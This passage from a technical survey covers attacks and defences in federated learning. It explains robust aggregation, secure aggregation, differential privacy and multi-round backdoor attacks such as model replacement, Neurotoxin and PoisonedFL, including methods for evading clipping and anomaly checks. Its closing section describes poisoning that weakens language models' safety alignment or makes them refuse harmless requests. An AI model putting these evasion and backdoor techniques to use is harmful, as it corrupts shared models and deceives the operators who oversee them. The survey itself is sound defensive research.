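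- A is the greatest distance of any poisoned client's gradient, so it measures the strength of the attack.

Both must stay finite whatever the parameters are. The loss must also be smooth and bounded below, and the noise from choosing examples must be limited. Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient during training falls to the order of

δ²A² for the plain mean, and ρ²ξ² for a robust rule,

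where δ is the share of poisoned clients. The number ρ describes how far the rule's output can be from the honest average, relative to the most distant honest update. It cannot be smaller than δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is at most a third.

In a linear classifier, false labels cannot make A arbitrarily large, because the size of the inputs limits the gradient whatever the labels are. Heterogeneity can make ξ as large as A. Suppose a sixth client joins the five honest ones and can use false labels to send any value from −10 to 10. The honest mean is 1, and the mean of all six values lies between −0.83 and 2.5, so it is wrong by at most 1.83. The median is −1 whatever the sixth client sends, so it is always wrong by 2.

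If the sixth client could send −1,000, the mean would be −166 and the median would still be −1. The result does not contradict the proof that one client can give a weighted average any value, because that proof requires updates of unlimited size. A is then infinite, and the bound for the mean gives no guarantee. The same happens if a client can submit inputs of any size.

The theory does not fully prove the claim in the paper's title, because it compares upper bounds and a rule may do better than its bound. Peng and colleagues show that no method that treats clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ². When A and ξ are similar, the mean achieves this order of error for any share of poisoned clients, but according to the paper's summary, the trimmed mean also achieves it when that share is small. The proof does not guarantee that A and ξ are similar.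 For a linear classifier with ten classes, nine honest clients holding one class each, and inputs of similar size everywhere, its formulas allow A to be almost eight times ξ. In the experiments, the two were close when each client held a single class.

An earlier version of the work, presented at a conference in 2024, covered only clients that compute gradients on all their data. The extended version adds random batches and momentum and reaches the same conclusion.

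### Where the mean won and where it lost

The experiments used ten clients, one of which replaced each label b with either 9 − b or the class to which the current model gave the lowest probability. Peng and colleagues compared the mean with four defences, two of which have not appeared earlier in this report. FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average. LFighter groups gradients into clusters and discards the clusters that look like label flipping.

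The mean was the least accurate aggregation method for a linear digit classifier when all clients had similar data. When each client held one class, every method lost accuracy, but the mean was the most accurate for the linear classifier and for neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also generally did best on such data with two or three poisoned clients.

The most detailed results are for a small network on MNIST, with the data divided according to a parameter β. A lower β concentrates each class in fewer clients.

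| β | Labels flipped by the poisoned client | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
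| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

With β = 0.1 and every label flipped, LFighter beat the mean by 11 points. The mean was best at every attack strength only with β = 0.01, the most extreme division. The paper gives one accuracy per setting and no measure of variation, so small gaps may be due to chance.

In the two rows for β = 0.01, the mean lost 9.5 points when all the labels were flipped, at least as much as any other method. It still finished first because the robust methods had already lost 3 to 14 points before any label was false, presumably by ignoring honest clients. On such data, the mean's advantage comes from avoiding this earlier loss rather than from resisting poisoning better.

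The advice to use the mean therefore suits a group of institutions with very different data, intact training software and checks on their inputs. Following it would be a serious risk if clients might send manipulated updates.

### A benchmark of attacks and defences

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers many more combinations, testing eight model poisoning attacks and seven data poisoning attacks, some of which also manipulate the update, against 17 defences and the plain mean. It trains a small network on MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clients receive either similar data or data divided with a β of 0.5, which is much milder than the most extreme division Peng and colleagues used. Training uses either FedSGD, with one local step per round, or a version of FedOpt that makes several local passes and amounts to federated averaging with equal weights.

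The table gives average accuracy under the eight model poisoning attacks with FedSGD. DnC removes updates that stand out along the direction in which updates vary most. FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise.

| Defence | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
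| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Centred clipping | 73.2% | 46.8% | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 52.1% | 26.4% | 41.1% | 24.2% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |

FLTrust lost the least on MNIST, but its trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' combined data. Bucketing did worst even when clients held similar data. The benchmark combined bucketing only with Krum, which also gave the worst results with bucketing in tests by bucketing's inventors, so these figures may not apply to bucketing with the geometric median. The benchmark's 17 defences did not include nearest-neighbour mixing.

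Attacks designed to resemble honest updates gained most from differences between clients' data. MinMax, for example, sends an update whose distance from every honest update is no greater than the largest distance between two honest updates. The more the honest clients differ, the more harmful this update can be. On MNIST with FedSGD, average accuracy across the defences under MinMax fell from 87.2% when clients held similar data to 27.6% when they held different data. Without an attack, it fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%. Random noise, which is not designed to resemble honest updates, did less damage when clients' data differed.

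Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for heterogeneous data. Their FedSGD results largely support this, but their CIFAR-10 results with several local passes do not. In the CIFAR-10 tests, DnC reached 75.4% when clients held different data and 76.5% when they held similar data, while the trimmed mean and geometric median did slightly better with different data. The task and how long clients train between rounds therefore also affect how much heterogeneity weakens a defence.

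When data is poisoned, the plain mean can keep accuracy higher than Krum or the median and still be more vulnerable to the attacks. On heterogeneous MNIST data with FedSGD, accuracy under the seven attacks averaged 94.7% for the mean, 75.7% for Krum, and 74.9% for the median. But the attacks caused the intended misclassifications 62.5% of the time under the mean and about 39% of the time under the other two. Most of these attacks plant backdoors, which overall accuracy does not reveal. A defense that works against one kind of attack may also fail against another. On CIFAR-10, averaged over both training methods and both divisions of the data, poisoned-data attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time against FLTrust but only 8.6% of the time against Multi-Krum.

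*BackFed*, a 2025 benchmark, found that several popular backdoor attacks and defences performed worse than their inventors had reported. According to a description of the paper on the website of a 2026 machine-learning conference, part of the gap comes from errors in the published code of several attacks, which had inflated their results, and many studies make unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. *BackFed* recommends that servers use a low learning rate and select a small share of clients from a large pool in each round.

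## When the server cannot see individual updates

Defences that compare clients, such as the median, Krum and FLTrust, require the server to see each update separately. Many federated systems prevent this because an update can reveal the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. The neural network for this task usually has at least one parameter per vocabulary word whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word. Anyone who sees the gradient can therefore list the words the user recently typed.

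Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this sum and nothing else.

### Masks that cancel

In the protocol of Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, clients first convert their updates to whole numbers. All arithmetic is modulo a number R, so results wrap around to 0 when they reach R. Each pair of clients u and v, with u before v in a fixed order, agrees on a random mask s_uv. Client u adds the mask to its update and client v subtracts it, so client u sends

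y_u = x_u + Σ_(v after u) s_uv − Σ_(v before u) s_vu (mod R).

Suppose three clients hold one number each, honest numbers lie between 0 and 33, and R is 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 75, and clients 2 and 3 share 20.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +40 +75 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | −40 +20 | 87 |
| 3 | 9 | −75 −20 | 14 |

The server adds 20, 87 and 14 to get 121, which wraps around to 21, the sum of 5, 7 and 9. It cannot learn anything about client 3's update from the number 14, because a random mask makes every value from 0 to 99 equally likely whatever the update is.

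Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If client 3 disappears before sending its number, the other two numbers add up to 7 instead of 12, because two masks remain in the sum. Clients therefore give one another encrypted shares of their secret keys in advance, and with enough shares the server can reconstruct the missing client's masks and remove them. But if client 3 was only slow, its 14 arrives after the server has learned its masks, and the server can calculate the 9. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask. The remaining clients help the server remove either a client's private mask or its shared ones, but never both.

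The protocol adds little traffic because pairs of clients exchange short random seeds and expand them into long masks themselves. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values each, a client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. *Flamingo* (2023), which presents a later protocol, explains that masks suit federated learning better than encryption that allows addition, because encrypting and decrypting such long vectors would take a lot of computation.

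The server takes much longer when clients lose their connections, because it has to regenerate every mask that a missing client shared with a remaining one. In a simulation by Bonawitz and colleagues with 1,000 clients and 100,000 values each, the server needed 4.9 seconds when nobody dropped out and 181 seconds when 10% did. SecAgg+, a successor from 2020, has each client share masks with only a few others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes distributing the aggregation itself, this reduces the server's overhead from the order of N² to N log N for N clients.

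### What the sum conceals

The updates 5, 7 and 9 have the same sum as 1, 1 and 19, but the first set has a median of 7 and the second a median of 1. The server receives data with the same probability distribution in both cases, so it cannot determine the median. For the same reason, it cannot compute the distances between updates that Krum and Bulyan need. It cannot run FLTrust either, because FLTrust needs each update's direction and length.

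An attacker can still send a large update despite the wrapping, because R must be large enough to hold the sum of all honest updates. That leaves room for one client to send a number as large as everyone else's combined. If client 3 wants the sum to be 90, it uses 78 as its update and sends 83 after masking. The server cannot distinguish 83 from the honest 14, and the resulting average of 30 is within the normal range.

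Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check inputs. They expect the server to detect an obviously malformed result and repeat the round with other clients, but not to detect a client that doubles its values. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no validation data with which to test the new model. Even when the server detects a problem, it cannot identify the client responsible by recomputing the sum without one client. The difference between the two sums would be that client's update, which the protocol is designed to hide.

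### Proving that an update is small

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a client prove a fact about its update without revealing the update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds these proofs to secure aggregation. Each client sends a *commitment* to every parameter, which is a sealed value that the client can no longer change, and a proof that the committed update lies within a bound. The server can add the commitments without opening them, and it can identify and discard any client whose proof fails.

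The bound can apply to each entry or to the length of the whole update. A proof about length uses the sum of the squared entries, which can wrap around in modular arithmetic. Modulo 100, for example, the square of 10 is 0, so a client could hide a large entry in a small sum of squares. RoFL therefore also requires proof that every entry is small.

A fixed bound on update length becomes too loose as training converges and honest updates shrink. In RoFL, clients can report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the bound at 1.5 times the median length. This reveals the length of each client's update, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy.

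The proofs take much more computation than masking. The table gives seconds per round with 48 clients. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the times for full proofs on the two largest models.

| Task and number of parameters | Secure aggregation only | Length bound | Length bound, compressed | Entry bound | Entry bound, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 26 | 122 | 20 |
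| CIFAR-10, 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 53 | 251 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10, 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 | 208 | 2,216 | 131 |
| Shakespeare text, 818,000 | 881 | 5,623 | – | 5,386 | 1,114 |

Compression trains the model in a random subspace with fewer dimensions. It lowered accuracy on the larger CIFAR-10 network from 85% to 82%. Proofs of length increased traffic 36- or 37-fold compared with secure aggregation alone, or 5- to 10-fold with compression.

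Random checks save time by testing only some entries, which the server picks after the clients have committed to their updates. If an attack needs 0.5% of the entries to exceed the bound, about 3,700 checks reduce the chance of missing it to one in 100 million. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the model, so large models benefit most. But if only ten of 273,000 entries exceed the bound, 3,700 checks would catch the client only about one time in eight. Lycklama and colleagues think that such an attack would have to be very sophisticated, but the attack on Krum by El Mhamdi and colleagues, which exploits large changes in single entries, is a reason for caution.

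A bound on the length of each client's update stops the crudest form of model replacement. Without it, one malicious client among the 30 in a round could make the model classify 7s as 1s by enlarging its update 30 times. A bound of 4 prevented this. The bound gives less protection against several malicious clients that each stay within it. With eight of the 30 malicious, the backdoor worked on more than half of the targeted images. A single client that took part in every round could also plant a backdoor for rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style.

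### Checks by the other clients

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) supports any check on a single update that can be written as a public arithmetic formula. Each client splits its update and a proof that the update is valid into shares for the other clients, who verify the proof together under the server's supervision. The server then receives the sum of the updates that passed. It learns nothing about an honest client beyond the validity of its update and whatever the sum of the honest clients' updates reveals.

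If m clients are malicious, reconstructing an update takes m + 1 shares, so the malicious clients cannot do it among themselves. The server must also recover the right result when m of the shares are false, which the error-correcting code can guarantee only if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. Accepting this limit lets the system remove bad updates and continue. A protocol that can only detect them has to abandon the round, so a single attacker could stop training. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round to train an MNIST classifier to the accuracy it reaches without poisoning.

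Checking the direction of an update against a public reference would fit this scheme, but Krum would not, because it scores each client using the other clients' secret updates.

In *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026), clients instead verify the untrusted server by checking that it has not tampered with the global model it returns. This protects clients from the server, but a correctly computed sum that includes a poisoned update would still pass the check.

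### Small groups, two servers and trusted hardware

The server could run secure aggregation separately in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group sums, much as bucketing does. One malicious client can still corrupt its group's sum, so smaller groups resist poisoning better, but they give less privacy. In groups of four, each honest update is hidden among only three others. The server also must not regroup the same updates, since overlapping sums could let it solve for individual clients' updates.

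A second option is to divide trust between two servers. A client splits its 9 into random shares, such as 62 and 47, which add up to 9 modulo 100, and sends one to each server. Neither share alone reveals anything. Each server can add up the shares it receives, and the two can then combine their totals. They can also check inputs together much more efficiently than a single server can. But if the servers collude, they can read every update. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on conversations with companies, that organisations have struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit as the second party.

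EIFFeL adapts proofs from systems with several servers. In those systems, one honest server is enough to keep an update private, but a bad update is guaranteed to fail the check only if all the servers are honest.

Trusted hardware runs the aggregation program in a protected part of a processor. Before sending updates, clients request evidence of which program the hardware is running. The program can then compute a median or Krum on unmasked updates and release only the result. This avoids most of the cryptography but requires clients to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's resistance to leaks. Bonawitz and colleagues suggested trusted hardware in 2016 for a much smaller task, protecting the exchange of keys.

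### Clipping and noise

Secure aggregation hides each client's contribution to the sum, but the sum and the trained model may still reveal something about one client. *Differential privacy* limits this leak. The system clips every update to a maximum length τ and adds random noise to the total. With n clients of equal weight, replacing one clipped update changes the average by at most 2τ/n, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size.

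Let M be the randomised training procedure, and let C and C′ be two sets of clients that differ in one member. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set E of possible models,

Pr[M(C) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(C′) ∈ E].

A small ε means that no client can make any outcome much more likely. To extend the guarantee to k malicious clients, replace them with honest ones one at a time. Each replacement costs a factor of at most e^ε, so

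Pr[M(C_0) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(C_1) ∈ E] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) Pr[M(C_k) ∈ E],

where C_i is the set of clients after i replacements. Normally distributed noise, a common choice, adds a small failure probability at each step. Certificates that count malicious clients can start from this inequality.

Let E be the set of models that classify green cars as birds, and suppose that honest training produces one with probability 0.1%. If ε is 0.1, ten malicious clients can raise this to at most 0.27%, and 50 can raise it to at most 15%. If ε is 1, the bound exceeds 100% with only seven malicious clients, so it guarantees nothing. The value of ε must cover all of training, and it grows with the number of rounds. The guarantee also requires somebody to enforce the clipping, since a malicious client will not clip its own update. Under secure aggregation, the server can enforce it with proofs like RoFL's.

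The same inequality limits detection when E is the set of models that set off an alarm. If the alarm goes off for 1% of honestly trained models and ε is 0.1, it goes off for at most 1.1% of models trained with one malicious client. A more sensitive alarm would reveal more about that client than differential privacy allows.

How much the noise hinders the server depends on who adds it. A server that sees the clipped updates can inspect them before adding the noise. If clients don't trust the server, each can add enough noise to protect its own update, but this leaves robust rules little information for telling malicious updates from honest ones. With a million parameters, updates of length at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every entry, the squared distance between two noisy updates is about two million and varies by about 2,800 by chance. The squared distance between the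 original updates is at most 4, so Krum's choice would be practically random. This much noise also damages the model, and Lycklama and colleagues consider the approach impractical in many situations.

### A conflict in principle?

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes trade-offs between privacy, security and model performance. Some of these trade-offs come from current protocols. Secure aggregation reveals a sum because sums are easy to compute under masks. General methods of secure computation could output a trimmed mean instead, without showing the server any update, but Lycklama and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive. Faster cryptography would ease this trade-off between privacy and security.

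Computing Krum securely would not protect the selected client's privacy, because the published result is that client's entire update. Identifying a malicious client raises a similar problem, because the server must learn something about that particular client. With EIFFeL, the server learns only whether the update passed a public test, but a poisoned update that passes remains hidden.

Limiting how much any single client can change the model helps protect privacy and reduces the damage from poisoning, even if the server cannot identify the attacker. But the clipping and noise that reduce an attacker's influence also reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data, such as the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

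## Attacks that build up over many training rounds

Clipping limits what a client can change in one round, but federated training runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds. An attacker who poisons a data set before training chooses the false examples once, without seeing the model that will learn from them, and those examples stay in the data throughout training. A malicious client receives the current model whenever the server selects it, so it can check how well its last attempt worked and adjust the next one. Between those rounds, honest clients keep training the model, and their updates may undo the attacker's changes.

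A simple model shows how these effects balance. Suppose that each malicious update adds a to the strength of a backdoor, and that honest updates remove a fraction r of the strength in every round. If the attacker takes part once every k rounds, the strength just after each attack settles at

a / (1 − (1 − r)^k).

With a = 1 and r = 5%, this is 20 for an attacker who takes part in every round, 2.5 for one who takes part in every tenth round and about 1 for one who takes part in every hundredth. If honest updates removed only 1% per round, the value for every tenth round would be 10.5. An attacker can therefore raise the value by sending larger updates, controlling more clients so that the server selects them more often, or planting a backdoor that honest clients rarely disturb.

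### Replacing the whole model

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), a malicious client trains a model that does the ordinary task well and also contains a backdoor. The client then enlarges its update so that, after averaging, the shared model is nearly identical to its own. The match is closest late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel one another out.

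The experiments tested the attack on two tasks. In the first, 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a particular feature as birds. The feature was green paint, racing stripes or a striped wall in the background, and only the attacker had images with these features. In the second task, 83,293 Reddit users were the clients of a next-word predictor, with 100 taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Neither backdoor requires the attacker to alter an input after training.

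One malicious client raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% in one round without changing accuracy on the main task. A client that poisoned its data but sent an ordinary update could not plant the backdoor in one round. The image test was narrow, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues held out only three photographs per backdoor and made 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them.

When the attacker controlled several clients over 100 rounds, model replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well on CIFAR-10 as data poisoning with 20%. In word prediction, model replacement with eight clients (0.01%) gave an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Random selection would pick one of these eight only about once in 100 rounds, so the average reflects roughly one enlarged update and its after-effects. The paper is inconsistent about how many clients data poisoning needs for the same effect. Its introduction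 gives 400 (0.5%), while its results give about 2,000 (2.5%), which are 50 and 250 times as many as model replacement needed.

How long a backdoor lasted depended on when the attacker planted it. Over 10,000 rounds of training a word-prediction model, backdoors from the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Early in training, honest clients are all learning the same common patterns, so their updates add up and overwrite the backdoor. Later updates reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and mostly cancel out. The choice of phrase also matters, but even a weak backdoor, which completed the common words "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds.

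In the image test, the server's learning rate was so low that each round moved the model only a tenth of the way to the clients' average. Honest clients therefore repaired the model more slowly, but the attacker offset the low rate by multiplying its update by 100 instead of 10. A low server learning rate, which *BackFed* recommends, thus protects against model replacement only if the server also limits the length of updates.

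### Getting past the server's checks

If the server inspects updates, the attacker can include the inspection in its own training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the malicious client minimise

α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (penalty for looking unusual),

where the classification loss covers both the main task and the backdoor. The penalty can be any measure that the server might use, such as the distance from the current model. A smaller α gives a less conspicuous update and usually a weaker backdoor.

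Krum made the attack easier. Honest updates are widely scattered late in training, so a backdoored model close to the current one has a good chance of getting the lowest score. Krum then uses that model alone, without averaging, so the attacker does not need to enlarge the update. The median resists a single enlarged update, but even without an attack it lowered word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

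With 1,000 clients in each round, clipping and noise failed to stop the backdoor if the attacker controlled at least 5% of them. Tighter clipping and stronger noise stopped it but badly hurt performance on the main task. Clipping was less effective against backdoors whose phrases needed shorter updates. Teaching the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" cut this to 27, because the model had seen fewer examples that contradicted that ending.

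### Does clipping stop backdoors?

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and treated each person as a client with about 100 images. The server selected 30 clients per round. The backdoor made the model classify 7s by certain writers as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the images under attack, which counteract the backdoor in every round.

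Without a defence, the attack's success depended mostly on the share of malicious clients, and the backdoor weakened when fewer than 1% were malicious. Sun and colleagues tested clipping against one malicious client per round, which knew the clipping length and trained its update to stay within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Clipping at 3 largely stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of performance on the main task. Clipping at 5 did not, but adding a little noise to the clipped updates weakened the backdoor further. The noise was too weak to give the clients meaningful privacy.

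*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated this experiment and extended it to text. On EMNIST, the backdoor reached about 88% accuracy without a defence and 16% with clipping at 5 and noise. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still had accuracies of 60% to 70% with clipping at 10. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets that the model classifies as positive or negative, backdoor accuracy was 43% with clipping at 15, and adding noise lowered it only to 35%. Update lengths are not comparable between models, so tighter clipping might have worked better on text, but the settings that were enough for digits cannot be assumed to be enough for text.

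Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded in *Attack of the Tails* with backdoors for rare inputs, which they call *edge cases*. One made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. Another made a digit classifier read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. These inputs are rare enough that honest clients have few examples to correct the model with, but not so strange that a filter for unfamiliar data would easily reject them. In the strongest versions of the attack, the malicious client repeatedly pulled its model back during training so that its update stayed within the clipping length.

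| | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs under attack | ordinary 7s by chosen writers | rare inputs missing from the original data |
| Honest clients hold them with correct labels | yes | no, except in separate tests |
| Malicious clients in the tests of defences | one in every round | one in every tenth round |
| Effect of clipping | stopped the backdoor if tight enough | did not stop it |

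Attackers who could manipulate their updates got past all five defences that Wang and colleagues tested: clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, a version of the geometric median, and weak noise. Attackers limited to poisoned data got past clipping and the geometric median but had trouble with Krum, which is stricter because it selects a single update. Stronger noise suppressed the backdoor but also lowered ordinary accuracy. Attacking less often slowed the backdoor but didn't prevent it if training continued long enough.

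The two studies differ mainly in what they assume about honest clients. When Wang and colleagues gave some of the rare images to honest clients with correct labels, the backdoor weakened, although it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of them. To use this as a defence, a server would have to guess which rare inputs an attacker will choose and collect correct examples of them. In a test where ten honest clients held correctly labelled images of Southwest aeroplanes, Krum never selected any of these clients, even though their data could have repaired the model.

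### Are backdoors hard to detect in principle?

Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are hard to avoid and to detect in general. Their main theorem connects backdoors to adversarial examples, inputs that a small change causes a trained model to misclassify. If changes of size at most ε can fool the model on m chosen inputs, then altering the weights of one layer by at most

ε√m / ρ

plants a backdoor for those m inputs and leaves all the other predictions on the data set unchanged. Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix that holds the layer's output for every example. The proof solves a system of linear equations: the new weights must give the old outputs on clean examples and the fooled outputs on the chosen ones.

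The system is guaranteed to have a solution only if the layer's outputs for all the examples are linearly independent. A layer with 1,000 units cannot meet this condition for 50,000 images, so the theorem does not cover many ordinary combinations of network and data set. The theorem also establishes only that harmful weights exist, and a malicious client still has to get them past the server's aggregation rule.

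A second result is that deciding whether a network differs anywhere from the correct labelling is NP-hard. NP-hardness only describes the worst case, and here every mistake counts as a backdoor, so a test that finds most of the backdoors attackers actually plant could still exist.

The last argument constructs a backdoor that gradient-based searches will almost certainly miss. Take inputs with n entries, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare a network that always outputs 0 with one that outputs a positive number only when the average entry exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold both networks output 0, so the gradient is zero and a search cannot use it to find the backdoor. The proof sketch sets the threshold at 1/2, which fails because half of all inputs exceed it. A threshold of 3/4 works, because the share of inputs above it is at most e^(−n/8), or e^(−98) for an image of 784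 pixels. However, real inputs are not spread evenly, and a defender who suspects a particular kind of rare input can test it directly. Wang and colleagues leave open whether some other defence would stop their attacks.

### Why backdoors fade after the attacker leaves

A backdoor is stored in parameters that honest clients continue to train. If it depends on a parameter that the main task also uses, an honest update may eventually move that parameter back. Backdoors triggered by rare inputs are harder to remove because few honest examples counteract them. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to parameters. In each round, honest clients make most of their changes to a small number of parameters. The attack estimates which ones these are from the previous round and stores its backdoor in the others.

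Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten text and image tasks, with a server that clipped every update. They measured a backdoor's *lifespan*, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until the backdoor's accuracy falls below 50%. The table gives results for a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. Ten clients took part in each round unless the table gives another number, and one of them was malicious in each round of the attack.

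| Test | Rounds with an attacker | Lifespan, ordinary backdoor | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| Small noise added by the server | 40 | 13 | 41 |

In these tests, Neurotoxin made backdoors last 1.6 to 3.8 times as long. The gain was greatest for the single common word, which is the hardest trigger to preserve because honest clients use it constantly. Noise hurt Neurotoxin more than it hurt the ordinary attack. Without noise, the ordinary backdoor in that test lasted 17 rounds and the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 70. Noise changes every parameter, including those that honest clients leave unchanged, so it weakens the protection Neurotoxin depends on.

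A backdoor that lasts 100 or 150 rounds is short-lived compared with the 2,200 rounds of the word-prediction experiments. As with flipped labels, an attack shortly before release is much more likely to succeed than an early one. Operators could therefore continue training with trusted devices before releasing a model. Zhang and colleagues found that a few more passes of training erased earlier backdoors, but durable ones take longer to erase. In systems that never stop training, a malicious client may be selected again and renew its backdoor.

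### Untargeted attacks that keep the same direction

An untargeted attack can fade in a different way, when its own updates cancel one another out. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured this on MNIST with a server that used the trimmed mean. They recorded whether the malicious clients pushed each parameter up or down, and how often this direction changed between rounds. Under the attack that Fang and colleagues tailored to the trimmed mean, about 10% of the directions changed per round during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later, more than 40% changed per round, and the model recovered.

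Suppose a defence reduces each malicious shift to one unit. After 1,000 rounds in the same direction, the shifts add up to 1,000 units. If the direction instead reverses at random in 40% of rounds, they typically add up to about 39 units.

Their own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction for each parameter before it starts and pushes in that direction in every round. Moving a network far enough in almost any random direction ruins it, so the directions need not relate to the task, and the attacker needs no honest client's data or updates. The same kind of steady drift defeats robust aggregation rules that keep no memory of earlier rounds, but PoisonedFL also adjusts the strength of its push from round to round.

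To make this adjustment, the malicious clients compare the shared model with an earlier copy, usually from 50 rounds before, and count how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction. If the server had filtered out the attack, about half would match by chance. In a model with a million parameters, 501,200 matches would be significant at the 1% level, although they are only 50.12% of the total. If the count is not significant, the clients send smaller updates. They do not need to know which defence the server uses, because they can tell from the model they receive whether their updates are affecting it.

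In the main experiments, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 genuine ones, and the server selected a tenth of all clients in each round. Xie and colleagues tested plain averaging and eight defences, including the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, clipping and FLTrust, on five data sets. PoisonedFL raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of aggregation method and data set, the final model was about as bad as random guessing or worse. In most combinations with a defence, PoisonedFL did more damage than seven other attacks, even when those attacks had access to every genuine client's update.

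All of these aggregation rules judge each round separately, so they are vulnerable to a steady drift over many rounds. Defenses that compare several rounds can also fail. FLDetector flags clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, so it misses PoisonedFL, whose updates are very consistent. Xie and colleagues then designed a detector for clients that keep pushing parameters in the same directions. The attack evaded this detector by reversing a small random part of the directions in each round, which reduced the damage only slightly.

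The eight defences did not include centred clipping with momentum. That method might do better, but it needs clients to take part regularly, and in these experiments the server selected each client in only one round out of ten on average. FLCert, one of the eight, trains several models on different groups of clients and takes a vote among their predictions. Its guarantee holds whatever the attackers do in any round, but not once a moderate share of the clients is malicious.

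### Federated tuning of language models

*Instruction tuning* trains a language model on examples of requests and suitable responses. Organisations may want to use federated learning for this because good examples are often private and expensive to collect in one place. Even without an attack, tuning can weaken a model's *safety alignment*, its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. According to *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), work on federated tuning therefore usually assumes that clients include safety examples in their training. A malicious client can exploit this arrangement to attack the model. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) addresses attacks on safety in this setting.

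*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* describes an attack with the opposite aim, which makes the model refuse harmless requests about a chosen topic. Malicious clients train on examples of refusals, and averaging carries the behaviour into the shared model. The experiments tested both poisoned data and manipulated updates, with 1% to 20% of clients malicious. The model refused requests on the chosen topics more often as the share of malicious clients rose. At 20%, it also tended to become less helpful and less safe in general, because honest instructions and safety examples made up a smaller part of the training data.

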